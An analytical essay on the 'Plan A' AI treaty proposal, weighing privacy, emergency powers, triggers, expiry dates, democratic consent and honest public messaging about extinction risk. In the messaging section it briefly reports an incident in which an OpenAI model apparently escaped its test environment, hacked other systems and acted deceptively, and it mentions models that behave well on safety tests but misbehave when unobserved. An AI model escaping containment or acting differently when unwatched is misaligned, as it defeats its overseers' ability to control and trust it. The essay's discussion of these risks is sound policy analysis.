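In its reply to the critic, the AI Futures Project argues that surveillance would be even worse under Plans B, C and D, and that only a shutdown could plausibly be less frightening. It expects that without a deal, fewer companies and countries would have leading AI, and the public would know less about how they train and use it. A government that controlled one dominant company could use AI to read whatever it liked.

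This is plausible if superintelligence is coming soon. If it isn't, many companies will probably go on competing, some people will keep using open models, and Plan A would reduce their privacy. The argument therefore can't persuade someone who rejects the forecast.

Alexander reduces this difficulty by pointing out that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan immediately. Even in the story, it remains politically unthinkable until 2028 or 2029, when an intelligence explosion is clearly approaching. If governments waited for such evidence, they would be less likely to impose the rules unnecessarily. He also expects governments to impose most of the same restrictions anyway, for worse reasons and with less benefit.

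### Safeguards that governments could drop

The critic's last point about privacy would matter even if the plan were perfectly designed. Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's compute, which is meant to stop either from leaving the deal. The plan has nothing comparable to make them keep zero data retention. If the American government began recording its own citizens' conversations, China would lose nothing and have no reason to retaliate. The critic calls privacy a "completely detachable part of the plan" and expects governments to drop it.

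Alexander has the same worry about another safeguard. He writes that a less idealistic government could pass the ban on open models, which concentrates power, without the requirement to publish algorithms, which spreads it.

The project asked the critic whether this wasn't also an argument against every other plan, and whether the critic had a better way to keep governments from becoming authoritarian. A government can break its promises under any plan, but what it would then have depends on the plan. After Plan A, it would have taps in the data centres and a population with no new open models, whereas after a law that only made AI companies submit to outside audits, it would have some reports about those companies.

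The earlier break-even calculation can show how much this matters. Suppose that Plan A does 0.02 units of harm with its safeguards and 0.20 without them, on a scale where a catastrophe is 1, and that it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points if superintelligence is coming. If there is a 25% chance that governments drop the safeguards, the expected harm is 0.065, and the plan is worthwhile when the chance of superintelligence is above about 16%, compared with 5% if the safeguards stay intact.

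Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at 40% should then support the plan unless they think governments are more than 78% likely to drop the safeguards. If the plan cuts the risk by only 20 points, that threshold falls to 33%. A person could easily think governments are that likely to break a promise about privacy, so the critic's point could decide the matter for someone only moderately hopeful about the plan. The point wouldn't change the mind of someone confident that the plan would prevent a catastrophe.

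### How much of the charge survives

The rules for factories and buyers don't threaten liberty in any unusual way, and Alexander has answered the charge that they do. He has also answered the fear about phones and laptops, as long as training a dangerous model still takes an enormous number of them. Both sides agree that the ban on open models would take away some of people's freedom, but disagree about whether the ban is worth that loss.

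The critics are right that the plan as written would let governments read most of what people do with the best AI, through the data centres that serve customers. The authors have mostly replied about government power over companies, but they have offered to drop the open-weight ban and extend zero data retention to much more computing. Those changes would meet much of the objection, though dropping the ban would also make it easier for terrorists to misuse AI.

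Neither change would stop a later government from switching on the recording. Equipment that never gave inspectors readable text would be a better protection than a promise not to keep the text, because a government that wanted to spy would first have to replace the equipment, and the other country's inspectors might notice.

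## Limiting emergency powers through consent, triggers and ways back

Even if superintelligence is coming soon and would probably kill everyone, a government would still have to decide which rules it may break to prevent this, who can give it permission, and how to restore ordinary freedoms afterwards. Governments have faced these problems in wars and epidemics, and their record is a useful guide to what an AI treaty should contain.

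### When an emergency justifies breaking the rules

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a "supreme emergency" can justify deliberately killing civilians, which is normally murder even in a just war. His main example was Britain's bombing of German cities. He thought Britain could justify it early in the Second World War because a Nazi victory would have been far worse than an ordinary defeat and was imminent, since Britain had no major ally and few other ways to strike at Germany. He condemned most of the bombing because it came after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war, when the Allies could win by other means.

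Human extinction would clearly be grave enough to count as a supreme emergency. Imminence is harder to establish, because nobody can watch superintelligence approaching as the British could watch the German army across the Channel. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is two years away, but other well-informed people expect it much later or not at all. If a disputed forecast were enough to prove imminence, an ambitious government could declare a supreme emergency almost whenever it liked.

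Under Walzer's looser test, a country may strike first if its enemy intends harm and is actively preparing to do it, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. AI companies don't intend to kill anyone, but several are trying to build superintelligence, and they may well become harder to stop. Imminence usually matters because it shows that no gentler option is left. With AI, the last chance to act might come before the danger is obvious. That is a reason for governments to act early, but gentler measures are usually enough at that stage.

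Most of Plan A doesn't need this kind of defence, since governments inspect factories and license dangerous equipment in ordinary times, but the last resort in MIRI's draft treaty does. Scher and colleagues would let any member sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, even in a country that had never joined, on credible evidence that someone there was trying to build superintelligence. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what would end it. The treaty would forbid using it as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government.

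The draft's definitions weaken these limits. Any unauthorised training run above the ceiling counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a run half the size of DeepSeek-R1's would qualify, even though people have used DeepSeek-R1 since early 2025 without catastrophe. Governments should reserve any right to bomb a data centre for evidence of something much closer to superintelligence.

### What happened after Covid-19

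Mowshowitz, who uses the pandemic as an argument for planning ahead, calls lockdowns and vaccine mandates "a crazy violation of liberty until the alternative is worse" in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He adds that people accepted them when the chance of dying was only a few per cent. (By most estimates, the disease killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected.)

Most democracies had lifted their Covid lockdowns by 2022, and most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired on schedule that March. But critics of emergency powers point to governments that kept these powers or used them for other purposes. The United States used a public health order, known as Title 42, to expel migrants until May 2023, long after most Americans had returned to normal life. Hungary's government replaced its pandemic emergency in May 2022 with a new one over the war in Ukraine,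 which let it keep ruling by decree. In China, health codes on people's phones controlled where they could go, and in June 2022 officials in Henan province changed the codes of more than 1,300 people to stop them from protesting about frozen bank accounts.

Older emergency measures have lasted much longer. Britain passed a temporary terrorism law in 1974 and kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent one replaced it about 25 years later. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it 45 years later. The state of emergency that France declared after the 2015 Paris attacks lasted almost two years and ended only after parliament had moved some of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

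People remember these cases because they lasted so long, so they aren't a fair sample. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Part of the difference probably arises because governments declare emergencies when their countries are already in trouble.

Lockdowns ended partly because almost everybody suffered from them and could see when hospitals were coping again. The emergency over Iran, which mainly supports sanctions, has little effect on most American voters, so presidents can renew it without much argument. Controls on AI chips would be more like the sanctions, because few people would ever meet an inspector. A successful policy would also look like a needless one, since there would be no catastrophe in either case. Supporters therefore can't rely on public impatience to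 end the controls and need to build in other ways to do so.

Mowshowitz had expected lockdowns either to solve the problem or to fail, and was surprised when they settled into an equilibrium. A pause in AI development could do the same if alignment research made slow progress, since Plan A lets the pause continue until alignment is solved.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that brings a measure into force. Vitalik Buterin suggests that the two sides of the AI debate choose some triggers now and agree to become much more open to a slowdown or pause if enough of them occur within a set time. His tentative examples are a super-pandemic, unemployment above 25% and "something involving slaughterbots" (autonomous killing machines). Sceptics don't expect the triggers to occur and worried people do, so both should accept the deal. Nobody would have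 to accept a slowdown until there was evidence that both sides had agreed to respect.

It is hard to choose which events should trigger emergency powers. High unemployment can have causes other than AI, as in the Great Depression, when the American rate reached about 25%. Unemployment could also stay low until it was too late to act. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's, so an intelligence explosion could begin while most people were still at work. A trigger based on how much AI research AI can do would track the danger more closely, but for now the companies themselves produce much of the evidence on this.

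Requiring several triggers reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real danger. Suppose there are three independent triggers, each with a 70% chance of occurring in time if superintelligence is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. If any one of them is enough, governments will respond 97% of the time when the danger is real and 27% of the time when it isn't. If they require two, these figures fall to 78% and 3%. If they require all three, they will almost never respond to a false alarm but will miss a real danger about two-thirds of the time.

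Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would expect the other side to honour it. Saunders saw a version of this problem at OpenAI. The company drew up a list of danger levels, and the highest, "Critical", included AI that could do AI research entirely by itself. The first draft didn't rule out releasing such a system, and a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. After Saunders and others objected, OpenAI promised not to release one without first reducing the risk. But the chief executive would still decide whether a system was safe enough, and could overrule the safety advisers.

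The same thing could happen in a government. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay its author drafted with AI systems, points out that in the plan's own examples of failure, the monitoring works and officials explain the alarm away. More sensors wouldn't fix that, but it would help if someone with no stake in the project decided whether a trigger had occurred.

Governments can also make the response automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participant complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions, although Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI law could similarly impose limits after a trigger unless the legislature voted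 to stop them. This would protect the agreement from officials who prefer to do nothing, but it would make a false alarm harder to stop.

### Adopting the rules in stages

Scher and colleagues describe one possible six-stage route to their treaty. The United States and China would start with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals or elections. Next they would set up secure communication lines, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before very large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate binding limits and test the monitoring, and in the fourth they would put the treaty into effect. The last two stages are preparing for superintelligence and eventually building it safely.

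Friedman, who considers Plan A politically implausible, recommends a similar beginning, with hotlines, advance notices and limited visits to civilian data centres. He wants concessions that either side can reverse, and would treat something like Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. People who disagree about whether to stop AI development could therefore support the same first steps. Each stage would also show whether the equipment worked and whether the other government kept its promises. This would be useful to know before signing a larger deal, since by Friedman's account Plan A estimates its own chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at 48%.

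The main danger is that the stages take too long. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. Nine years from now is 2035, well after many of the advocates expect superintelligence.

A slow start could also lead to harsher rules. The computing needed to train an AI of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a rule that lets people keep 16 leading chips outside monitored sites would have to allow less than one after three years to give the same protection. If someone had already trained a dangerous model by then, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which Scher and colleagues accept would take more invasive measures.

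Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should instead start by regulating its own companies and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese developers largely build on American progress. An American law wouldn't need other countries' consent, and Congress could repeal it if China raced ahead. But if he is wrong about how much China depends on American research, the United States would lose some of its lead before it had an agreement.

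### Expiry dates

A measure with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters win the argument again, so its opponents don't have to win a vote to repeal it.

Under the MIRI draft treaty, the head of its technical body could immediately tighten the limits on training, chip ownership or research in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it, which would require the agreement of both the United States and China, the council's first members. The treaty itself, by contrast, would have no end date. All members could attend a review every three years, but only the council could amend the treaty, again by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force for everybody. Any country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other members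 could still attack it if they thought it was building superintelligence.

The draft borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members had more say over how long it would last. They agreed to an initial term of 25 years when it began in 1970, and in 1995 they chose to extend it indefinitely. An AI treaty could give its members a similar choice after a much shorter term.

In 2004, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter kind of expiry for emergency powers. A president could act alone for a week or two, but would then need a majority of the legislature to approve the powers for two months. Each later two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%, so a fairly small opposition could eventually end the emergency.

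That would suit a response to a terrorist attack better than a ten-year delay to superintelligence. The table shows a measure's chance of surviving ten years if every renewal vote were equally likely to pass.

| Time between votes | Renewals needed | If each vote has a 99% chance | If each has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 59 | 55% | 5% |
| One year | 9 | 91% | 63% |
| Three years | 3 | 97% | 86% |

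A lapse could be disastrous under Plan A, because developers could use all the chips that had accumulated during the delay. A sensible compromise would let some powers run longer than others. Registers of chip owners could last for several years at a time, while bans on research and any power to read customers' conversations would need frequent renewal. The deal would then survive even if one of the more intrusive powers lapsed.

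Expiry dates do little if lawmakers renew powers out of habit, and work better when lawmakers learn something new between votes. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, let American officials demand business records in secret. Congress extended it repeatedly with little change until Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. At the 2015 renewal, Congress ended the mass collection, and in 2020 it let the section lapse. Any renewal of AI controls should therefore come with a public report on how officials have used them.

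### Courts, Congress and the states

In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them. If a president took over a company's data centres, the company could cite this ruling. But in 1944, the Court had upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast after accepting the government's claims about the military danger. Courts protect people best when judges can assess the danger for themselves, which would be difficult if the evidence about an AI system were highly technical and secret. Plan A's rules on research transparency could help, because judges could hear from experts who didn't work for the government.

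Friedman objects that a president can't act for the whole American government. He also notes that agencies have overlapping powers and that state governments influence energy and construction. He thinks the plan assumes that the United States can direct industry as China can, and that China is as open to auditors as the United States is. In his view, any credible deal needs domestic laws that can survive a change of leader.

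A 2025 Senate vote supports his point about the states. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a temporary ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes. The ban would have blocked most state laws aimed at AI without putting national rules in their place. Senators might accept a treaty that replaced state laws with stricter national rules, but a president couldn't assume they would.

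Congressional approval would be slow, and 34 senators can block a treaty, but approval might also make the deal last longer. New START, which the Senate approved in 2010, stayed in force until its term ended, despite Russia's suspension. President Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, and his successor soon withdrew from it. Two cases can't prove much, but a president who avoided Congress to save time could get a deal that lasted only until the next election.

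### What a poll can authorise

Advocates often say that the public is on their side, and cite the Future of Life Institute's finding that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) says that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this finding. The institute surveyed about 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Its 64% combines people who wanted developers to wait for proof of safety with people who never wanted superintelligence.

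Earlier polls show that people can support a pause for different reasons. According to Roussel and colleagues, 43% of respondents to a 2023 YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. About 60% of people supported a six-month pause in AI development. Some supporters must have had other worries, such as losing their jobs, and might not want a treaty designed to prevent extinction.

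A result like 64% shows that a politician who proposes strict limits isn't defying public opinion, and it gives legislators a good reason to hold hearings and draft a bill. But it doesn't show that people would accept Chinese inspectors, a ban on some kinds of research or a longer wait for new medicines, because the question didn't mention any of these. A libertarian who hoped companies would hold back voluntarily could give the same answer as someone who wanted MIRI's treaty. Americans are also only about 4% of the people such a treaty would affect.

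An election would provide stronger consent. In Plan A's story, AI dominates the presidential election of 2028, and the winner starts carrying out a plan the following year. Even in that election, many people would vote for the winner because of taxes or immigration. Congress could give more specific consent by voting on a published text, and legislators could first ask a randomly chosen group of citizens to spend several weekends hearing from both sides.

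Under the Statement on Superintelligence, consent would matter at the end of the emergency as well as at the beginning, and governments should decide beforehand how to measure it. Otherwise, both supporters and opponents of the ban could reject any poll that went against them.

### A few people deciding for everyone

Saunders thinks anyone making a decision that could end in disaster should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. He criticises the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, for keeping its work secret from most of Congress. When a risk affects the whole world, he would also consult people in other countries and try to find out what the public thinks.

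He accepts that wider consultation can take too long or help an enemy. But he wants officials who cite secrecy to identify a specific threat, and he suggests asking people about hypothetical situations before they arise. At the very least, some decision-makers should have no conflict of interest. He doesn't think people who have spent years building a system, or even making it safe, can judge its dangers properly. The same concern applies to people who have spent years designing a treaty.

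Nate Soares of MIRI has defended the idea that a small group that first builds a controllable, highly capable AI might have to use it, without such authority, to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Critics asked why so few people should control humanity's future. Soares replied that a competent worldwide effort would be better, but that none existed, and that doing nothing would let the world end. He agreed that the group mustn't decide how the future should go, and said it should remove the immediate danger and then return the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for people's values to improve. As an example of what to avoid, he asked readers to imagine that the Romans had made their morals permanent.

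This is a good rule for what emergency powers should do, but it is less reassuring about who would hold them, because Soares relies on the group to give them up willingly. He expects that anyone competent enough to solve alignment would probably also be willing to hand over the power that came with solving it.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that good intentions aren't enough. The physicist Leo Szilárd helped start the American project by warning President Roosevelt that the bomb was possible. In 1945 he organised a petition asking President Truman not to use it until Japan had heard the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. The petition never reached Truman, and the general in charge of the project looked for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. Saunders concludes that nobody should give power to people or institutions that can't be held accountable.

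Plan A's last step, giving AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers, is hard to reconcile with Soares's rule. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that humans would still run everyday policy because the AIs would let them. Voters probably couldn't take those powers back the way they could repeal a law on chip inspections. The handover therefore needs much broader consent than anything else in the plan. The emergency that justified the inspections can't justify the handover, because the world would already have a working pause by then.

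### Countries outside the deal

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. Under MIRI's draft treaty, their governments could join and suggest amendments, but the council wouldn't have to adopt them. The council could invite some of them to its debates and might later add members. Countries that stayed out couldn't buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues limit the number of decision-makers so that the treaty can change quickly when the technology does.

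Kokotajlo says Plan A would eventually include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Instead of a global regulator, each government would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did. Alexander describes most of these countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. He calls including them a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

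Friedman disagrees about their power. Taiwan makes most of the leading chips, the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories need, and South Korea and Japan supply other essential parts. He expects all of them to bargain for security guarantees, exemptions or money. If he is right, these countries will get a real say because the deal depends on them. Countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh, which together have hundreds of millions of people but no chip industry, would not have that leverage.

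These people haven't consented to the default path either. Scher and colleagues think that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten individuals could control the first superintelligence. A council of two governments is more representative, but it would be easy to improve. Other members could elect a few representatives to vote on lifting the restrictions and on how to share the benefits, while the United States and China kept the power to respond quickly to a violation.

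### Disputes between the United States and China

In Plan A's story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can keep learning on the job. Such an AI would be very valuable, but after its release it could also acquire abilities that nobody had tested. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

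*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this isn't a procedure for settling disputes. Countries sign agreements partly to settle disputes without brute strength, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Under Plan A, a failed negotiation could end with each side destroying the other's chips, and the critique asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

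A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and still thought its choice was best. The member argued that transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would be a significant improvement on the present situation, even without a formal procedure. The critic answered that governments wouldn't sign, because they would be accepting a definite danger from a rival to avoid an uncertain one from AI, and the rival might use its power for other reasons. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by wrecking both countries' computing. Nuclear deterrence also works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them that an intelligence explosion had begun.

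How much a procedure would help depends on what each government wants. Roussel and colleagues modelled two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough, each will pause whatever the other does. If both fear losing the race more, both will race. Sometimes the leader pauses while its rival tries to overtake it. Fair rules for disputes would help most in the remaining case, where both prefer a joint pause but will race if they expect the other to, because the rules would give each side a reason to expect the other to keep its word.

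Kokotajlo expects the two governments to cooperate much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials constantly in touch. Such contact would prevent some misunderstandings. But those allies had a common enemy, and they fell out soon after defeating it.

Under the MIRI draft's formal procedure, a country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can investigate, demand extra monitoring or call for sanctions. This could work against a smaller country, but it would fail in a dispute between the United States and China because the council acts only by consensus, so each could block a ruling against itself.

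Another part of the draft handles such disagreements better, by requiring inspectors from both countries to approve every training run above the lower threshold. If they disagree, the training doesn't start. This rule would have settled the dispute in Plan A's story without a threat or a tie-breaking vote. But either country could block harmless work to hurt its rival, and the one further behind in AI would have less to lose if both did so. The treaty could limit this abuse by making inspectors give written reasons and letting the company appeal to experts from other countries, who would have to decide within a few weeks.

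## Telling the public the truth about a disputed danger

If advocates mislead voters about a treaty's purpose, the voters' support for it is weak consent. People who want a long delay to superintelligence mostly want it because they fear extinction, but many of their potential supporters are more worried about jobs, children or electricity bills. Advocates may be tempted to campaign on those worries and keep quiet about extinction.

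### Whether to name extinction

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares argues against avoiding the subject. He thinks avoiding it is dishonest and that people notice, because an argument the speaker privately considers secondary never quite explains what the speaker wants. He also thinks it is unnecessary, and gives the example of a dinner where guests who were concerned about AI brought up terrorists. An elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years.

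Soares adds that these dangers need different remedies. A law against deepfakes does nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence, and even good rules on bioterrorism might do little. He doubts there is time to talk to the public about familiar problems first and work up to superintelligence over many years.

His evidence about politicians comes from his own meetings, and politicians who agree to meet him are probably more interested than most. The point about remedies is stronger. Some campaigners have found allies among people who oppose data centres for their water and power use. But Plan A would let the world's computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033, so an advocate of Plan A who recruited those allies without mentioning this would soon, and deservedly, lose their support.

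The same question arises about the remedy. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kokotajlo telling Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. If every adviser proposes only what seems politically possible, politicians never hear what advisers think would work. Advisers may also be wrong about what is possible. But a bold proposal can use up attention that a modest one needed. Advocates can reduce this problem by also publishing a fallback, such as the looser transparency rules that the AI Futures Project would accept. A member of the project calls these "filtered transparency" in the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

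### Which messages persuade

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for starting with familiar harms. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. To test this, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

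This method forces people to choose, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages worked. The test also had no control group, so it can't show whether a message about extinction makes people more or less likely to act than no message.

A randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, suggests the same conclusion. The trial's figures come second-hand from a forum post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

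Environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, in which case 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. The post also compares two campaigns from early 2026. The biggest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people in London, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

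But according to the same post, ControlAI, a campaign with a team of three, succeeded by talking about catastrophe, persuading more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures. This fits Soares's experience. A legislator who gives someone an hour can follow an unfamiliar argument that a survey respondent couldn't follow from one sentence.

Hearing the case at length seems to help persuade the public too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a Harvard talk and discussion about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something close to it rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, nobody raised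 their estimate and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to come and was already unusually worried. The difference between newcomers and experts is also a reason for advocates to be careful, because newcomers may not have heard the best counterarguments.

Evidence of a real incident may work better than statistics or famous names. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to scripts. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively, in an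 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. An advocate who cites the incident must describe it accurately. It shows that a model can break out of a test and deceive people, which makes a loss of control easier to believe, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

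The participants supported six measures, including government testing, incident reports and an off switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so an advocate can honestly recommend those measures on ordinary grounds. Still, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that support for AI oversight ranges from 59% to 78% depending on how the question is framed. Hardly anyone, however, would think job losses or deepfakes justified delaying superintelligence by ten years. An advocate for such a delay may begin a conversation with jobs, but should raise the risk of extinction before asking for support.

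### A story that is also a plan

Plan A combines what its authors expect to happen with what they want governments to do, in one continuous story. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique and improve the plan before publication, called the result "selective optimism". His criticism, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are included for realism. Many other readers had the same difficulty. For example, the authors predict that AI will dominate the 2028 election, but they only hope that the winner will adopt their plan.

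Krier also complains that such stories blur description, prediction and recommendation. The project concedes in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it wishes it had done better here, and that this is partly why it wrote a supplement on the plan's assumptions. It defends the format by saying that most AI policy papers avoid real claims about the future. Writing a full story also exposed contradictions, because the authors often found that an idea they liked clashed with another part of the plan and had to choose between them.

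That helps the people writing the plan, but detail can mislead readers. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though their event was less likely, since every Californian flood is also a North American one. The added detail made the flood easier to imagine.

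Detail can also make a good plan look unrealistic. Marius Hobbhahn, an early reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, at first thought Plan A was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right, but then decided that the problem was simply very hard. If a story has 20 independent steps and each is 90% likely, the whole story has only a 12% chance of coming true, but the plan may still be the best one available. Readers need an estimate for the plan as a whole, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors do give, and a label on each major event to show whether it is a forecast, a recommendation or a plot convenience. This information should be in the main text because few people will open a supplement.

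Ngo suggested removing the dates because people would fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then have mocked the plan for having none. Dates make a forecast easier to check, but an advocate shouldn't choose an early one for effect, and may gain little by doing so. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment in which researchers told different groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The people who heard the early dates were not significantly more alarmed.

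### When the predicted danger does not arrive

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would misuse it, for instance to write fake news in bulk. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have cited the episode ever since. Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, lists other warnings that went too far, including predictions that AI-generated content would by itself destroy democratic institutions. He complains that it is hard to find a futurist who takes responsibility for past predictions.

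A false alarm can lead governments to restrict people needlessly, and it makes the next warning less believable. How much trust an advocate loses depends partly on how confidently they stated the forecast. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be careful or alarmist, and expects the disasters an alarmist predicts not to happen 90% of the time. If a careful speaker calls a disaster practically certain, the listener expects it not to happen perhaps 5% of the time, so one failed prediction lowers the chance that the speaker is careful from 50% to about 5%. If the speaker had given the disaster a 50% chance, the listener would expect a careful speaker's forecast to be followed by no disaster half the time, and the chance that the speaker is careful would fall only to 36%.

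Even a perfectly calibrated advocate will often look foolish. Someone who warns of ten separate dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, should expect nine of them not to happen. It is unclear whether the public has already tired of warnings about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites surveys in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60%.

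Some warnings look false because people acted on them. Lazar gives the example of algorithms that discriminate against minorities, which have so far done less harm than the research literature might have led people to fear. He thinks this is largely because researchers exposed the problem early and proposed ways to reduce it. His explanation is plausible, but an advocate could offer it after any failed prediction.

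Advocates should make their errors easy to see by publishing, in advance, a probability and a date for the main event, along with forecasts for earlier milestones. Someone who expects AI to automate all AI research by the end of 2028 could say now what share of a company's research they expect AI to lead by the end of 2027, how outsiders would measure it, and how low the figure would have to be for them to stop recommending a treaty. Advocates could also predict what researchers would find during a delay if the danger were real, such as models that kept passing safety tests but misbehaved when there were signs that nobody was watching. If researchers looked hard and never found this, the case for continuing the delay would weaken.

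The AI Futures Project already does some of this. It has graded its earlier scenario. In the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a member also invited sceptics to say when they expected AI to pass a published list of milestones, even if their answer was "never". If sceptics answer, readers will be able to see their errors too.

Krier's complaint about "constant alarmism" is partly about how people use these forecasts. He thinks advocates keep applying a "state of emergency" framing to the next decade, after earlier fears that nobody would adopt safety measures proved wrong. The project replied that it opposed alarmism, which it defined as spreading exaggerated fears, but that Plan A wasn't an example. This reply addresses the definition of alarmism more than Krier's worry, because even a reasonable fear can lead people to accept powers they would otherwise examine closely.

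### Disagreement and misrepresentation

The project's reply to Krier opens with a list headed "False Representations" and says his criticism "seriously mischaracterizes" the plan. Some entries concern the plan's contents. Krier had quoted the plan's remark that no central planner has authority to regulate AI worldwide, and said the project considered this a fundamental problem. The project replied that it had mentioned the lack of a planner only as a constraint and wasn't proposing one. Anyone can check this by reading the passage in context.

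Other entries are about what the plan would do. Krier thought it would leave too little room for trial and error, and the authors answered that "the exact opposite is true". They may be right, but he could have read the plan accurately and still expected it to leave too little room.

One reader counted 16 quotations in the list, agreed that some looked like misrepresentations, and asked the authors to say which were only disagreements. A member of the project looked again and still found all of them misleading "to varying degrees", but was too busy to go through them and offered to try again if people wanted. The reader answered that the post blurred misrepresentation and disagreement so heavily that it was hard to tell how much there was of each. Another reader called the reply "too angry" and said parts of it had improved their opinion of Krier.

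Krier's own tone hadn't helped. He called the plan an "administrative utopia" run by a "cadre of elites". But the people proposing it were asking the world to trust their judgement and accept a drastic policy, so they had more to lose by seeming unfair. Accusing a critic of misrepresentation implies that he was careless or dishonest, and it gives the plan's supporters a reason to ignore his other points.

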